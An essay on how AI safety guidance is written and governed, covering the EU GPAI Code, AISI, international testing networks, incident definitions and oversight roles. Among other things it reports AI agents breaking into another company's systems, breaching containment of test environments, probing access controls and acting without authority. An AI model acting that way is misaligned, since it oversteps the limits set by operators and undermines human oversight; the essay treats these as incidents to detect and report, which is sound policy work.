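Companies have the models and most of the evidence about how models fail. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI was best placed to reconstruct what the agents had done beforehand. But a developer sees little of what goes wrong at its competitors, and it has a commercial interest in what officials recommend.

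University researchers usually have less at stake and long experience measuring things that are hard to measure. Preregistration, in which researchers fix their questions and methods before they collect data, came to AI testing from medicine and psychology. But academics rarely have an unreleased model to test, or enough computing power to test one thoroughly.

Government has legal authority and secret intelligence about who might misuse AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has described hostile actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance and biological weapons. But a public speech doesn't contain enough detail to design a test, and the useful details are classified.

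A project on nuclear weapons shows how a government agency's knowledge can help a company build a safety tool. Anthropic wanted to detect dangerous nuclear questions, but much of the knowledge of which questions are dangerous is secret. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave the company a list of warning signs that the agency was free to share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about, say, reactors or nuclear medicine. This did not require the agency to reveal its secrets or Anthropic to hand over its users' conversations. In early tests on artificial conversations, the classifier was right about 96% of the time.

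Sound guidance depends on many such exchanges. Developers have to supply working models, sometimes with the usual refusals switched off, and honest accounts of past failures. Researchers have to report results in enough detail for the developer to reproduce them. Officials have to turn secret knowledge into guidance engineers can use, and explain why they rejected a suggestion. The table lists four arrangements for some of these exchanges.

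| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who writes | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI Code | Nearly 1,000 people from companies, civil society, universities and governments | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | A finished code, after three public drafts |
| AI Act Scientific Panel and Advisory Forum | Independent experts on the Panel; business and civil society on the Forum | The AI Office, with advice from both | Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents |
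| AISI's good-practice programme | AISI, developers and other governments | AISI, together with developers | A statement of the practices AISI thinks most urgent |
| International network of AI institutes | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | The institutes | A best practice document on automated testing |

### Drafting the GPAI Code

Under Article 56 of the AI Act, the AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to participate in drafting codes of practice, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". The AI Office opened the process to all these groups in July 2024. Nearly 1,000 people joined the first online meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

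The AI Office divided the thousand or so participants into four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical measures to reduce risks, and companies' internal governance. It appointed outside experts, many of them academics, as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired the group on technical measures. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works at Stanford, chaired the governance group.

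The chairs worked in rounds. They based the first draft on a public consultation and a workshop with model providers. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced it on 14 November. Participants had two weeks to comment in writing, and during that time the working groups met, one each day. According to the AI Office's notice, *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the chairs reported on their progress at these meetings and invited "a balanced set of stakeholders" to speak, and everyone else could express their views interactively. After more meetings and provider workshops, the chairs finished the second draft on 19 December. A third followed in March 2025, with comments due by 30 March. The Commission had planned to finish by May but published the final Code in July.

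Publishing every draft was a strength because anyone could compare versions and ask why a measure had disappeared. The chairs' independence is harder to judge. The AI Office chose them and set their timetable, and the European Commission and the member states had to endorse the result. The chairs also needed a text that the leading developers would sign, since a voluntary code with no signatories is useless. That gave those developers considerable leverage over the code, whoever wrote it.

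### The EU's advisory bodies

The AI Act also created two standing bodies that advise the officials who now enforce it. Members of the Scientific Panel serve in a personal capacity, and the Act requires them to be independent of every AI provider. Members of the Advisory Forum instead represent commercial and non-commercial interests, which the Act requires to be balanced.

The Panel has had more influence so far. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026, and they held a special meeting with Commissioner Virkkunen on 9 October. They then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked for every instance in which a model had breached containment, meaning that it got out of the environment the company meant to keep it in. This is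 a good use of outside scientists. A lawyer might have asked only about incidents that caused damage, but a researcher will also want to know about harmless escapes, because they show how often containment fails.

The Panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. AI Office staff described their first enforcement actions and the subjects they wanted scientific help with. The members then planned initial work on evaluations, cyber risks, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If the Panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert, which may lead the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model.

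The Forum met a week earlier, on 16 November, and dealt mostly with its own organisation. Its members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, one for the commercial members and one for the non-commercial members, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, represents the non-commercial members. The commercial members' co-chair is an executive at Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, rather than at one of the American developers that dominate arguments about the Code. The members also discussed AI companions and AI agents, two subjects on which the AI Office may want advice.

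Both bodies advise officials but don't write guidance themselves, so their work will matter only if officials act on it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether officials do unless the AI Office publishes the advice it received.

### AISI and the developers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory basis. On 12 October 2026, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced a programme to develop good practice with companies, other governments and outside partners. The announcement followed the prime minister's promise in September to work towards principles and standards for building the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

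AISI argues that AI capabilities have outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks now arise earlier, while a developer is still building a model. Most testing has focused on the weeks before release, so managing risks during development would be a substantial change. AISI will contribute what it has learned from three years of testing and hopes the resulting practices can later inform formal technical standards, but it says it is not seeking to "mandate requirements".

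A company has good reasons to take part. The AI Security Institute (AISI) employs specialists in attacking AI systems, and its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI in which these specialists look for weaknesses in safeguards. The developer gets a free and unusually skilled attempt to break its product, and AISI learns first-hand which safeguards hold up, something it couldn't learn from a survey of published papers.

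The arrangement depends on goodwill, which lapsed temporarily in September. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that, at about that time, Anthropic declined for the second time in a month to submit a model. AISI regained access after 17 days, at about the time it launched its programme.

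A 17-day delay can be serious because testers often get a model only shortly before release. The delay could take up the whole period in which a developer can still easily fix what they find. Better relations with developers would not solve this problem, because a foreign government caused the delay. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in November that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It called for statutory powers of access.

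Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should instead depend less on early access. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests, and AISI could help set requirements for private testing firms. This work would be useful, but AISI probably could not give good advice about frontier models for long without seeing them.

### The international network

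The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) brings together institutes from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members adopted the new name after talks in San Diego in late 2025, and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

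In San Diego the members also discussed testing methods with researchers and companies. They met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a major machine-learning conference, with industry and civil society present. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the members had completed their first best practice document by then. Outsiders in Seoul could therefore influence the next document more than the first.

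NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. It covers tests that a computer can mark, and assumes the evaluator is using somebody else's questions. Much of the advice is ordinary scientific method, such as defining what to measure before choosing a test, keeping full logs, and checking a sample of the automatic marking against human judgement.

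The advice on elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows what it can do, is more specific. If an evaluator tunes a prompt on the same questions used for the final score, the score will partly reflect the tuning. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends dividing the questions into separate sets. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 72 to tune the prompts, and 24 only once, for the final score. These proportions are a rule of thumb, and a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning.

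The document does not cover how to interpret results, how to attack a model's safeguards, how to measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, or most of the problems specific to testing agents. Some of these omissions are sensible, since NAAIMES refers readers to other documents, especially NIST's draft on benchmark testing. Omitting agents is harder to justify because they caused the incidents of 2026, though governments that disagree about regulation can agree more easily on technical details such as how to split a set of questions. The members plan to give agents particular attention next.

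The document may still gain legal uses that its writers did not give it. The GPAI Code requires signatories to run valid and reproducible evaluations. A company that followed the advice of ten governments' testing experts, including the EU's, would have a decent argument that its evaluations met this requirement.

### An older model: the NIH Guidelines

These arrangements have little power over a company that loses interest. American biologists found a partial solution in the 1970s, when they worried about recombinant DNA, genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms.

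Scientists raised the concern themselves in 1973, when participants at a research conference wrote to the National Academy of Sciences about possible hazards. The Academy asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who worked in the field, to lead a committee. In July 1974 Berg's group publicly asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, to prepare guidelines. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that precautions should match the estimated risk of each experiment. NIH published its guidelines in June 1976.

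The guidelines sorted experiments into four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one. They called for weakened strains of bacteria in riskier work and prohibited a few experiments. Following them was a condition of NIH funding, though they were not a regulation. A university that takes NIH money for this kind of research must apply the guidelines to all such research, including projects that others fund. NIH used this power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who lost grants after treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the necessary approval.

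The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies, because companies did not depend on NIH grants. In 1977 Congress considered several bills to extend the guidelines to industry but passed none. Companies generally followed the guidelines anyway. By 1980 they could voluntarily submit their plans to NIH, which promised to protect their trade secrets. NIH's committee reviewed proposals such as Eli Lilly's to grow large volumes of engineered bacteria for making insulin.

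These companies had several reasons to comply. They relied on university scientists who already worked under the guidelines, and a good record helped them argue that legislation was unnecessary. Local governments were also prepared to act. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

NIH's experience is an encouraging precedent for how to write AI guidance. Scientists who understood a risk described it early, officials turned their concerns into funding conditions, and NIH relaxed those conditions from 1978 onwards as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated. Enforcing such conditions would be harder for AI, because frontier research takes place mainly in companies that raise their own money, and a funding agency cannot discipline them by withholding grants. Government contracts are the nearest equivalent,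 but a developer with enough private customers can do without them.

The biologists' process also had a flaw that the process for writing AI guidance shares. Most of the people at Asilomar were deciding how to restrict their own profession, and they largely set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. In 1978 the government responded to criticism of this kind by enlarging NIH's advisory committee and adding more members from outside the laboratory sciences.

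### Consultations and industry influence

Most outsiders influence guidance by commenting on a draft. Consultation is cheap and open, but it favours organisations that can assign staff to read a long technical text in two weeks. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even people who praised the GPAI Code's open drafting process thought its speed and technical difficulty kept some groups out.

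A more serious accusation was that large technology companies had weakened the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reached this conclusion after investigating the drafting. Its *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. The European Writers' Council, a participant in the process, made a similar complaint in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

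Industry also had complaints. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups as led by members of civil society.

The Commission's own announcements mention workshops for providers, so the unequal access is not really in dispute. It is much harder to establish whether that access changed the text. The third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every provider of the most capable models had to assess to a list of optional ones, the kind of change critics feared. But the chairs may have had legal reasons, because the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination does not require an advanced model. Meta did not sign, so it presumably did not get what it wanted either.

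Officials need to consult developers, who know things about cost and feasibility that nobody else does. But they can publish a record of meetings, the written submissions, and a reason for each important change between drafts. American agencies could also answer significant comments on guidance, as they must for binding rules. Disclosure should extend to anyone who helps with the drafting. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had complained to the European Ombudswoman about conflicts of interest in the Code's preparation, and said the Commission had not answered their concerns.

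Trying out a draft can also bring in people who would never write a formal response, and those who struggle to fill in a form can give very useful evidence about it. Uuk reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for assessing how certain AI systems affect fundamental rights, and that it has invited organisations that will have to use the template to test it first.

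### Secondments and staff who change sides

Institutes learn only some of what they need from reports and meetings, and get the rest by hiring or borrowing people. An official who has trained large models, for example, can tell when a company's explanation makes no sense. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, became research director of the British taskforce that grew into AISI while keeping a university post. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

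People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic, which had signed a testing agreement with the institute. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. Nothing suggests that either of them acted improperly in office, but officials who expect to work for a developer one day may go easy on it without noticing.

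The usual remedies are a waiting period before an official may join a company they dealt with, a ban on lobbying former colleagues, and a rule against staff working on their previous employer's models. The body that then advised former British ministers on new jobs told Sunak not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office. Stricter rules could deter researchers from joining institutes, which already pay less than developers, if leaving meant a year of unemployment. Short waiting periods for most staff, with longer ones for people who negotiate with companies or approve guidance, seem a reasonable compromise.

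### Access and money for academics

Most academics study AI models as ordinary customers do, after release and with the safeguards on. Those who try to make a model misbehave may break the company's terms of use and lose their accounts. In March 2024, researchers and others published an open letter asking developers for a "safe harbour", a promise not to suspend or sue people who test models in good faith and report what they find. This is one of the easiest remedies to adopt, since it requires no new technology and no disclosure of secrets.

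Access to unreleased models is harder to arrange because each additional tester adds a risk of leaks, so developers choose a few specialist organisations. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists AISI and Apollo Research, a British non-profit at the time, among those that tested an early version of an Anthropic model. AISI's access began on 22 September 2025. The model was apparently Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released one week later, leaving enough time to run existing tests but not to develop new ones.

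A developer that chooses its own testers can stop inviting the ones who embarrass it, and the testers know this. European law gives academics a way to get access without owing it to the developer. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to demand information the Panel needs from a provider, and the Commission can appoint outside experts, including Panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf.

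Grants deal with the shortage of money and computing power. Britain has announced an £11 million fund for new methods of checking AI systems, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and AISI runs grant programmes for outside researchers. The largest AISI programme, the Alignment Project, started in 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Company money pays for research that might not otherwise happen, but some of the academics best qualified to criticise a developer have therefore accepted its support. This conflict of interest is less serious if a public body chooses the projects and the researchers are free to publish without the funder's consent.

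### Confidentiality and withheld data

Companies share more when they trust recipients not to disclose what they learn, so nearly every arrangement depends on confidentiality terms. Some terms also protect the testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic gives external evaluators access with zero data retention. Without it, government testers could hardly enter questions based on classified information. The evaluators gave Anthropic summaries of their first findings, which the company tried to reproduce.

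Other terms determine what the public learns. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for being as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, except where the material is dangerous, such as working techniques for defeating safeguards or test questions about biological weapons. AISI describes this approach as "selective disclosure". It rightly gives companies no obvious grounds for keeping something secret because it is embarrassing, but private contracts may be less strict. Anyone writing guidance should ask whether testers can publish without the developer's approval and whether they may report a serious finding to a regulator.

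Companies have the most reason to withhold information about incidents, because describing a failure frankly helps competitors and may help people who want to sue. Aviation in the United States addressed a similar problem in 1976 with a system in which pilots report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A technical institute could collect AI incident reports and share their lessons in the same way.

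The scheme would not transfer perfectly to AI, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. An engineer reading about an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test might well guess whose it was. California's experience will soon show how much this matters, because from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymized summary of the safety incidents that developers report under SB 53.

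## What an AI safety guidance document contains

Much of the work of drafting guidance is settling questions such as what counts as an incident, because incident reports are only useful if the people who send and receive them agree on the answer. A drafter has to decide what legal force to state, whom to address, how to define the terms and which systems to cover. The drafter also has to work out the recommendations, the records to ask for, the examples, the standards to cite, where to send reports, and what has to wait for a later edition. The October practices on AI incidents from NIST, NSA and CISA are a good example because they include nearly all of these parts.

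### Legal status and audience

The agencies call their ten practices "voluntary" in the opening sentence, where readers need to learn it. Drafters more often make mistakes later, in their choice of verbs. By convention, standards bodies use "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for permission. If a voluntary document is full of "must", an engineer cannot tell which sentences state legal requirements. A careful drafter keeps "must" for existing duties and cites the law that creates them. The GPAI Code uses "Signatories will" throughout, which is appropriate because signatories are making promises.

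The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though they said the practices may also apply to deployers of such agents. That is a small group, but in its press release the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations that use AI to adopt the practices. An accountancy firm with a chatbot would find little of use in them. When officials promote guidance to organisations it wasn't written for, small companies waste time on it, and some will conclude that official advice on AI is not for them.

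Officials may also address companies over which they have limited power. The UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published in November 2026, sets out expectations about AI agents for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Most of the FCA's rules bind only firms it has authorised. A technology company therefore needs to know which expectations the FCA could enforce against it directly, and which will apply to it only through contracts with its banking customers.

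### Definitions

The US agencies define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. An agent that obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page has been instructed, so the agencies do not treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. An agent that pays a supplier without authority has caused a control incident, even though it has not hacked anything.

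The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents, which NIST had already defined. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The NSA's press release undid some of this careful drafting by describing control incidents as "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The full document counts an agent's escape from its test environment as an incident if the breach is significant, even if the agent then does nothing else. The press release arguably doesn't, because nothing happened in the outside world. Similarly, if a customer unwittingly asks an agent for something that the company running it has forbidden, and the agent complies, it has crossed the operator's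 limits while doing what the user intended. A company that trained its staff from the press release might record neither event.

Near-misses are harder to define. The agencies use the term for an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, of Leiden University, think it is unclear what counts as a near-miss even in ordinary cybersecurity. They propose four categories, based on whether a person or a system intervened and whether the intervention was active or passive. Agents make the problem worse because they are persistent. If an agent tries to get past a thousand access controls in an hour and all of them block it, a company could record a thousand near-misses, one, or none on the grounds that the controls worked as designed.

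For now, the agencies ask each organisation to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores. That lets developers start at once, but nobody will be able to compare one developer's incident count with another's. Setting criteria in advance is still better than deciding case by case, because a company that has just had an embarrassing accident has a strong reason to prefer a narrow definition. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes three phases, based partly on the rules for aviation and nuclear power. Developers first define what counts as an incident, before any occur. When one does occur, they promptly notify a government agency, which helps to contain it, and they then improve their defences.

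### The trigger

A document's trigger is the test that brings a system into its scope. The EU and California set theirs by the amount of computing used in training. Everyone with the figures will get the same answer, but computing is only a rough proxy for danger. The US agencies instead describe the systems in words. Their description follows the risk more closely and will not go out of date when developers learn to train models with less computing. However, each company has to decide for itself whether its agents are "highly capable" and its supervision is "limited". This matters little while the practices are voluntary, but a legislature that wanted to make them compulsory would have to write a more precise test.

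A trigger can also depend on what a system is for, which is how the EU identifies high-risk systems. The Commission's draft guidelines show that this approach leads companies to argue about their own marketing.

### Recommended practices and the evidence to keep

The agencies arranged their ten practices in the order in which a company would need them.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff |
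| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly |

The agencies list short, numbered actions under these headings, each beginning with a verb. Under the second practice, for example, a company is to run drills, create a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and work with independent auditors and evaluators. This format is useful because a manager can assign each action to a named person and later ask whether they did it. A few items are much vaguer, such as the advice to "abide by good engineering practices", which will not change what engineers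 do because they think they already follow it.

Lists like this often have two other weaknesses. The first is the phrase "where possible". Drafters need it because companies differ, but it lets a company skip a measure without thinking about it. Asking the company to record why the measure was impossible takes little effort and mostly solves the problem. The second is the lack of priorities. The five stages are ordered by time, not importance, and a laboratory with three security engineers can't do everything in its first month.

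Besides the incident evidence covered by the fifth practice, good guidance asks companies to keep routine records, such as which version of a model they tested, what the results were, who approved the release, and why they departed from a recommendation. US prosecutors now ask whether a company can reconstruct what its agents did, and the company cannot create those records afterwards. Drafters often write "document your process" without specifying what to record or how long to keep it. The opposite mistake is to ask for so much that staff write for an imagined inspector. A drafter can test each requested record by asking who would use it to make a decision.

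### Examples, standards, reporting and unfinished work

A definition's examples help most when they cover borderline cases. In a footnote, the US agencies list control incidents that involve no hacking, such as an agent that moves physical machinery or contacts outsiders without permission. Without the footnote, readers with a cybersecurity background would probably have missed these.

A longer example can test a whole procedure. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* ends by applying its three phases to a hypothetical spear-phishing attack, in which fraudulent messages are tailored to their recipients. Drafters should work through a full case like this even if they never publish it, because doing so exposes missing steps. Published examples cause problems when they are too easy or when readers assume a short list is complete.

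References to existing standards let a company build on work it has already done. Many of the US agencies' items end with a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to managing cyber risk that many organisations already use. For instance, the item on severity scores ends with RS.MA-03, the code for categorising and prioritising incidents. A company that follows the framework already has somebody responsible for RS.MA-03, and can extend that person's job to AI agents. The item on giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task has no code, perhaps because explaining tasks to software was never part of conventional cybersecurity.

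References go out of date, though. The agencies also built on the third revision of SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a workshop in May with more than 400 participants identified updating that guide as an area for future work. The agencies cited editions by number, so readers can at least tell when a reference is out of date.

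Three of the ten practices concern reporting, which suggests that the agencies care a lot about hearing of incidents. A reporting channel needs a recipient, a deadline, a list of what to include, and a statement of what the recipient may do with the information. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers should tie cyber reporting to the public purposes it serves. The purpose largely determines how the channel should be designed. A report meant to warn other developers should arrive within hours and can leave out who was at fault. Officials who want to hold the company to account need a fuller report and can wait for it. If a single form is used for both purposes, it will probably arrive too late to warn anyone, and lawyers will probably have removed the candid parts.

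The agencies end with areas for future work, which include incident severity scores and using AI systems to test critical systems by attacking them. Listing gaps is good practice because readers may otherwise assume that whatever the guidance leaves out is allowed. But the lack of severity scores is a serious gap, since the agencies let the severity of an incident affect which practices apply. NIST's workshop report lists another gap, which is how to divide responsibilities between developers, deployers and users. A hospital whose AI agent misbehaves, for example, can't yet tell from official guidance whether it should call the developer.

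### The Safety and Security chapter of the GPAI Code

The US practices cover one kind of event, while the Safety and Security chapter of the GPAI Code covers the whole life of a model. It is for providers of models with systemic risk, and the 2025 text contains ten commitments:

1. **Framework.** The company writes a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. It keeps the framework up to date and gives it to the AI Office.
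2. **Identifying risks.** It looks for the systemic risks that its model could pose. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. **Analysing risks.** It evaluates the model, works out how harm could come about, estimates the likelihood and severity, and continues to gather evidence after release.
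4. **Deciding whether the risks are acceptable.** It compares the results with criteria that it has set in advance, and does not proceed if the risks are unacceptable.
5. **Safety mitigations.** It adds protections, such as filtering training data or releasing the model in stages, and makes sure that they hold up when people try to defeat them.
6. **Security mitigations.** It defines which attackers it means to withstand, and protects the model's weights against them.
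7. **Model reports.** It explains to the AI Office what it found and why it thinks the release is justified.
8. **Responsibility.** It decides who manages systemic risk, gives those people resources, and promotes a healthy attitude to risk.
9. **Serious incidents.** It tracks serious incidents and reports them. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.
10. **Documentation and transparency.** It keeps records for the AI Office and publishes summaries where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks.

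The fourth commitment is the most important, but it is less strict than it looks because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code constrains those criteria, for example by calling for measurable levels of risk and a margin of safety, but it does not set a level of danger above which every company must stop. Two signatories could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions and both comply. The model report is therefore the main safeguard, because it lets officials see and challenge the company's reasoning.

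### Commitment 8: who is responsible

A company with a good framework can still release a dangerous model if everyone assumes somebody else is checking. Commitment 8 is meant to prevent this. The European Commission's October 2026 report concentrates on Measure 8.1 because it most needs clarification. This measure divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities.

Banks have used a similar division for decades, with separate people taking risks, monitoring them and auditing the whole arrangement. The table lists who the Code suggests should hold each responsibility. The questions in the last column are illustrative.

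| Responsibility | Task | Typical holder | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A committee of the board | What did the committee last ask management to change? |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to incidents | Executives in charge of research or products | Who can stop a release? |
| Support and monitoring | Help the owners and check on them | A chief risk officer or similar executive | Can this person see test results without asking the owner? |
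| Assurance | Check that the arrangements are adequate and tell the board | Internal auditors, and outside ones where appropriate | When did the auditors last report a failing, and to whom? |

Suppose that, a week before a release, a test suggests that the model may be much better at planning cyberattacks than its predecessor. The head of research owns the risk and has to decide what to do, probably under pressure to keep to the release date. The chief risk officer sees the same result, can argue for a delay, and can take the matter to the board committee if the head of research refuses. Some months later, auditors check whether the evidence reached the right people unedited. If the head of research also does the chief risk officer's job, nobody is in a position to object, and the committee may never learn that there was a decision to make.

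The Code presumes that a company has met Measure 8.1 if it follows a specified arrangement, in which the executive who monitors the risks must not also run the activities that create them. This arrangement is not mandatory. A company may allocate the responsibilities differently to suit its own structure, but the measure is then harder to interpret.

The Commission's report uses the ordinary methods of EU law: it reads the words literally, compares them with the surrounding text and related law, and considers their purpose. It also applies two general principles. Proportionality means that a duty should be no heavier than its aim requires. *Effet utile* means preferring a reading that makes the provision effective. These methods can support different answers on whether one executive may hold two roles. The words arguably allow it outside the presumed arrangement, and proportionality favours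 leniency towards a company with 40 employees. But purpose and *effet utile* count heavily against it at a large developer, because people who monitor their own decisions provide little oversight.

The report then draws on the analysis and on best practices from other safety-critical industries to set implementation priorities for all three measures and provide a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A checklist suits this measure because much of it can be verified. A company must describe in its framework how it allocates responsibilities, so an official can read who holds each one and ask to speak to that person. The report is legal research about the Code and has less authority than the Code itself. A company with a good reason to depart from a checklist item should record the reason and go ahead.

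Compliance with the remaining measures is hard to verify with a checklist. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but in a company short of chips, a team that wants to run a long evaluation competes with the team training the next model. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Even a dishonest company could survey its staff and set up a channel for raising concerns, so officials would learn more by asking for an example of a junior employee who delayed a release, and how that affected the employee's career.

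### Classification by example: the EU's draft guidelines on high-risk systems

The European Commission used a different style for its draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems, published on 19 May 2026. The AI Act imposes extra duties on these systems, and the guidelines, which are very long, are devoted to helping companies work out whether they have one.

The draft consists of three documents, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. One gives general principles. Another covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. The third covers a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, and gives examples of systems that fall within each use and systems that don't. Including both kinds of example is valuable because a company that sells software for scheduling job interviews learns little from being told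 only that software for rejecting applicants is high-risk.

The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. The Commission anticipated that this would give providers an incentive to describe their products in ways that avoid the high-risk classification. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Any exclusion must be clear, concrete and coherent across all the company's materials. Slaughter and May note that an exclusion in the terms of service will not be enough if the sales team is promoting the system for a high-risk use.

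A company that sells a general office assistant with the slogan "ask it anything", but bans recruitment in clause 14 of its terms, probably has a high-risk system. It can change the slogan and the product, or accept the duties that apply to high-risk systems. A provider that consistently excludes recruitment may avoid those duties, even though some customers will still use the assistant to sort job applications. The Act gives a customer that changes the system's purpose in this way the responsibilities of a provider. That is logical, but a small employer is unlikely to know that it has taken them on.

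Examples also go out of date faster than principles. A list of products written in 2026 will include few of those on sale in 2028, so readers will have to reason by analogy. They will also rely more on the general principles as the examples age, which is a good argument for publishing both.

### Expectations that follow supervision: the UK's Information Commission

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commission (formerly the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO), based its guidance on its work with particular companies. It had been working with the largest developers, and ten of them changed their data practices (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). On 8 October 2026, the regulator announced these changes and a set of expectations for everyone who develops generative AI models.

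An expectation tells companies what the regulator will look for when it applies the law, without adding a new rule. If the regulator negotiates with the largest developers before publishing its expectations, it learns more about what is feasible, and other companies find it harder to argue that a measure is impossible. But a small developer may then have to meet expectations that came out of conversations it did not take part in.

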